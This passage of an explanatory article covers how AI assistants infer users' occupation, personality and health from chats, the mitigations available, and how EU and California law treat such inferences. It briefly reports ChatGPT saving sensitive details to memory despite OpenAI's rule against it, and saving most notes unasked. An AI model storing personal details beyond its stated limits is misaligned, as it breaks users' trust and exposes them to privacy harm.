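Dash and colleagues designed Attribution Shield, which uses an open model to predict what ChatGPT might save in its memory. If the predicted note is sensitive, the tool warns users while they can still change the message and suggests a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

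The team tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged 94% or 100% of the new versions to reveal less about the user's own actions, depending on how the team had adapted the model. Two researchers judged that ChatGPT's answers remained useful in 87% and 91% of cases.

This is a much easier test than the adversarial loop. GPT-4o only had to say which of two wordings was more private, not whether it could still infer the fact. Someone who asks how to quit cannabis may well use the drug, even if the question avoids the word "I". The study also did not test whether ordinary users would notice the warnings and accept the suggestions. Still, such a warning addresses a problem that Wang and colleagues identified, because users do not have to foresee the inference.

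### What providers can limit

A provider could train its model to refuse requests to profile people. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 refused none of their requests, Anthropic's Claude refused 2.8% and Google's PaLM 2 refused 10.7%. Many of the comments that PaLM 2 refused to analyse concerned sensitive topics such as domestic violence, so a safety filter unrelated to profiling may have caused the refusals.

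There seem to be no comparable figures for current models, but GPT-5.4 does not refuse all such requests, since it guessed personality and occupation in the 2026 experiments.

Even if models reliably refused to guess users' attributes, inference would still be possible. An intruder with stolen logs could use an open model not trained to refuse, and a provider could use a trained classifier, which cannot refuse. A model could also rely on an unstated assumption about the user while answering an ordinary question. And a model that refused every request to guess attributes could not act as the attacker in a protective rewriting loop.

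Limits on memory offer narrower protection. OpenAI's rule against saving sensitive details unless the user asks apparently did not always work in the donated accounts. The company's examples of such details include race, religion and health but not occupation, so ChatGPT could save a user's job even if it followed the rule. Deleting a saved note also does not delete the conversations it came from.

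A temporary chat keeps a conversation out of the assistant's memory, which meets the needs of participants who wanted inferences to expire after a task. The provider's servers still process the messages, and the model can still make inferences during the conversation. The user also has to choose this option in advance, and people often don't foresee what a text will reveal.

Deleting a conversation can remove it from the history, but it cannot reverse a decision that someone has already based on an inference from it. An inference stored elsewhere, such as an advertising category, would have to be deleted separately. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people made little use of chatbots' privacy controls and often misunderstood what deleting data achieves.

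Running the whole assistant on the user's device would protect conversations from the provider more completely than any of these measures. Someone who gained access to the device could still read the conversations, and the assistant would reveal part of a request whenever it searched the web or used an outside service. The user would also have to use a smaller model, since the strongest ones run on their providers' servers.

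## How data protection law treats inferred traits

Users who can't prevent an inference may still have legal rights over it. In the European Union, most of these rights come from the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, and the AI Act restricts a few uses of inferred personality. California gives its residents rights over inferences that a business uses to build a profile. Neither the EU nor California generally forbids companies from guessing someone's job or personality. The user's rights depend mainly on what the guess reveals and how the company uses it.

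### Whether a guess is personal data

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (2016), any information about an identifiable person is personal data, even if it is false or the person did not supply it. In Nowak (C-434/16, 2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, because "any information" includes opinions and assessments. By the same reasoning, a note in a user's account reading "probably a nurse" is personal data even if the user is a teacher.

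Inferring a trait from chat logs is usually profiling, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. This includes predicting things such as work performance, health, interests and behaviour. A company may profile people if it has a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. Under recital 47, whether they override it depends partly on what the person can reasonably expect. A provider could therefore justify using a guessed occupation to improve its answers more easily than using it for something the user would never expect.

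Users can ask for a copy of their personal data, but the copy will include inferred traits only if the company has stored them. A model's activations may contain information about a user's gender for a fraction of a second, and an access request a month later would probably not recover it. The separate right to move data to another service covers only data the user provided, so it probably excludes inferred traits.

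Inferred traits are also difficult to correct. The CJEU noted in Nowak that exam candidates cannot use the right to rectification to change wrong answers afterwards, because the accuracy of data depends on their purpose. A user could presumably have "nurse" changed to "teacher", but a company might defend "probably a nurse" as an accurate record of its software's estimate.

### When a guess becomes a decision

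Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Automatically rejecting a job applicant would normally be significant enough, while choosing a friendlier tone would not.

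In SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), a bank refused a person a loan after a German credit agency calculated the probability that they would repay it. The CJEU held that calculating the probability was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A company that sold employers conscientiousness scores based on chat logs could be in the same position as the credit agency, even if the employers made the final choice.

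### Guesses that reveal something sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Occupation and personality are not on the list, but either can reveal information that is. For example, "priest" suggests a religion, "union organiser" suggests union membership, and a very high neuroticism score might suggest an anxiety disorder.

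The CJEU considered such indirect clues in August 2022, in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20). Lithuanian law required the heads of organisations that received public money to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations included the name of the person's spouse or partner, so readers could often deduce the person's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing the names meant processing special-category data. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the ruling bars the online publication of name-specific data about declarants' partners and close relatives.

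The dispute was partly about wording. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which might suggest that indirect clues to health do not count. According to Wiggin, another law firm, the CJEU rejected this reading because it would distinguish between types of sensitive data and conflict with the rest of the regulation. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains that a company processing data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive facts therefore needs an exception under Article 9 as well as an ordinary legal basis.

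Two later rulings bear even more directly on attribute inference. In Meta Platforms (C-252/21, 2023), the CJEU held that the prohibition applies even if the sensitive information is incorrect or the company was not looking for it. In Lindenapotheke (C-21/23, 2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even when the medicines need no prescription and may be for someone other than the customer, because a probable connection between the customer and the medicine is enough. Similar reasoning could protect the nurse's husband who asks an assistant about a patient's medicine.

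It remains unclear how strongly data must indicate a sensitive trait to count as special-category data. A partner's name is nearly conclusive evidence of sexual orientation, while a neuroticism rating based on ordinary requests to an assistant is little better than chance. If any clue were enough, almost every chat history would contain special-category data, and providers would need explicit consent or another exception to process it. The law is clearer when a company records "has an anxiety disorder", since that label is health data even if it is false.

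### The case for a right to reasonable inferences

In 2019, the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that EU law protects inferences less well than the data people provide. They concluded that people could check the facts a company held but had little power over what it inferred from them. Part of their evidence was a 2014 ruling, YS (C-141/12), in which the Court of Justice of the EU held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not itself the applicant's personal data. In a later ruling, Nowak, the court gave assessments more protection but did not let people use data protection law to have an assessment redone. Zaman and Garimella cite Wachter and Mittelstadt for the claim that privacy law overlooks the risks of inferred data.

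"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes a new data protection right. It would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data were an acceptable basis for it, why it was relevant to the decision, and how accurate the method was. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

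Later case law has weakened their argument in two areas. The rulings on indirect clues protect many inferences about health and beliefs, and SCHUFA brought some scores under the rules on automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 2025) also strengthened the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

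None of these rulings requires a company to prove that an ordinary inference is likely to be right before using it. The GDPR has a general accuracy principle, but it is hard to apply to a label such as "introverted", which no payslip or public record can disprove. Wachter and Mittelstadt's criticism therefore still holds for personality labels that affect only advertisements or an assistant's manner. If providers had to show that these labels were accurate, they would struggle to justify trait ratings based on ordinary requests.

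### When chat logs count as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Under recital 26, a person is identifiable if anyone could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling them out, given the cost, time and available technology. Text with names replaced by codes is pseudonymised, and remains personal data for a company that can reverse the codes. However, in EDPS v SRB (C-413/23 P, 2025), the CJEU accepted that such data may not be personal for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone. The same redacted chat log could therefore be personal data for the provider but not for a research group that receives it.

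Zaman and Garimella argue that chat logs remain personal after explicit identifiers are removed, since a model could still infer donors' attributes from what is left. But inferring an attribute differs from identifying a person. Their study of 1,057 donors used two genders, four age brackets and four countries, which gives 32 combinations with an average of 33 donors each. Even if a model had guessed all three attributes perfectly, most donors would have shared their combination with others. If it could also assign each donor to one of 50 occupations, there would be 1,600 combinations, and many donors would be the only one in theirs.

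EU regulators' 2014 guidance on anonymisation sets three tests that are stricter than a search for names: whether someone could single out a person, link records about them, or infer an attribute with significant probability. The filtered histories would have difficulty passing the last test. The guidance is not binding, though, and the legal question is still whether a person is identifiable.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

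In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily have counted as personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The EU's data protection authorities opposed this change in February 2026, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

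The member states rejected the new definition in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the member states want to clarify when someone is identifiable and simplify how companies respond to "unfounded or excessive" requests. The second change could affect users who ask for their inferred data, depending on what counts as excessive. An earlier Council draft had also dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights network.

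The most disputed part concerns AI. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the member states' text would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful without consent. Rudl (2026) is more cautious in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writing that companies would still have to rely on a legitimate interest and that people could still object. If noyb's reading is right, providers could infer users' jobs with less justification than they need now.

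None of this is law yet. Rudl reported that Parliament was due to agree its position in February 2027 and could then begin negotiating with the member states. In December 2026, however, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in its article *Digital Omnibus* that talks within Parliament had been paused because its largest group was divided.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates how people develop and use AI systems, and applies alongside the GDPR. Several of its rules concern inferred traits or emotions.

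| Use | Rule | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring based on behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personality | Banned if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | 2 February 2025 |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Banned if based solely on profiling or on personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Banned if based on biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
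| Evaluating job applicants | Allowed, but high-risk | Originally 2 August 2026, since delayed |

The social scoring ban could apply if a landlord used a personality score from someone's chats to refuse them a flat, since the chats had nothing to do with renting. The crime rule does not stop software from supporting a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition mostly does not cover chat logs. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, which comes from the technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face. The Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret the ban the same way. It can cover software that infers anger from someone's typing rhythm, but not from the words they type. An employer could therefore have an assistant analyse the mood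 of workers' messages without breaking this ban, although the GDPR would still apply.

Hiring software is high-risk under the EU AI Act if it filters applications or evaluates candidates. The Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list because they do only a narrow or preparatory task, but it does not exempt systems that profile people. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that the EU's deregulation drive is delaying the Act. The Commission had proposed that the duties start by December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so they probably do not apply yet.

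### California's rule on inferences

California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly includes inferences in its definition of personal information. The state's attorney general and his deputy explained how this works in Bonta and Lee (2022), *Opinion No. 20-303*. Two conditions must hold:

1. The business drew the inference from information of a kind listed in the law, such as online activity, employment details or another inference.
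2. The business used it to create a profile, meaning to predict a characteristic of the consumer.

A business that infers a customer's habits or tendencies has created a profile and must disclose the inference on request, even if it used only public records. Working out a full postal code to deliver a parcel, then deleting it, does not create a profile.

The opinion rejects the argument that a business does not collect an inference if it generates the inference itself. The right to know covers information collected "about" a consumer, not only information collected from them. Businesses may protect trade secrets, but Bonta and Lee point out that disclosing an inference does not require disclosing the algorithm behind it. A business that withholds an inference as a trade secret must explain why and ultimately prove that it is one. Courts often give such opinions weight but are not bound by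 them.

California's right to delete is narrower, because it covers information collected from the consumer. An inference probably falls outside it, even if the messages used to make the inference are covered. Since 2023, Californians have also been able to ask businesses to correct inaccurate information. California's current definition of deidentified data addresses inference more directly than recital 26 of the GDPR, because it requires that the data cannot reasonably be used to infer information about a particular consumer.

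New regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. The duties cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education or health care. Businesses must tell people in advance that they use such technology, explain its logic on request and usually let people opt out. Advertising does not count as a significant decision under the regulations, so these duties do not apply to most personality-matched advertisements.

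### A note reading "probably a nurse, anxious"

Suppose an assistant, without being asked to, saves this note about the nurse's husband after he asks several questions about her patients. Most notes in the audit of donated ChatGPT memories were also saved without a request from the user. The table shows what he could do under each law, assuming both cover the provider.

| What he wants | European Union | California |
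|---|---|---|
| To see the note | He has a right to a copy, normally within a month | He has a right to it if the provider uses it to predict his characteristics, normally within 45 days and at most 90 |
| To correct "nurse" | He can ask for a correction, though the provider may defend "probably" | He can ask for a correction, with the same possible dispute |
| To correct "anxious" | He can dispute it or add a statement, but may be unable to disprove it | He can dispute it, but the provider may weigh the evidence differently |
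| To delete the note | He can if, for example, he withdraws the consent it relied on or the processing was unlawful | He probably has no right to, because the provider inferred it |
| To stop its use in advertising | He can object to direct marketing, and the provider must stop | He can opt out of its sale or sharing, but not necessarily of the provider's own advertising |
| To challenge a job rejection based on it | If the decision was solely automated and significant, he can usually demand human review and an explanation | From January 2027, he can ask for an explanation and may be able to opt out or appeal |

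The AI Act gives a user no general right over an assistant's stored guess about his occupation, because storing the guess does not by itself make the assistant high-risk. If an employer used the guess to screen him for a job, the Act's hiring rules would apply once they are in force.

The user's strongest claim in Europe may concern the word "anxious" in the provider's note about him. If the word describes his mental health, the provider needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, probably his explicit consent. Without one, it must delete the note. If the word only means that he worries a lot, the ordinary rules apply. In California, he could ask the provider to limit its use of the note if "anxious" counts as health information. The word alone doesn't show which meaning is correct, so a regulator would probably look at the messages behind the note and how the provider used it.
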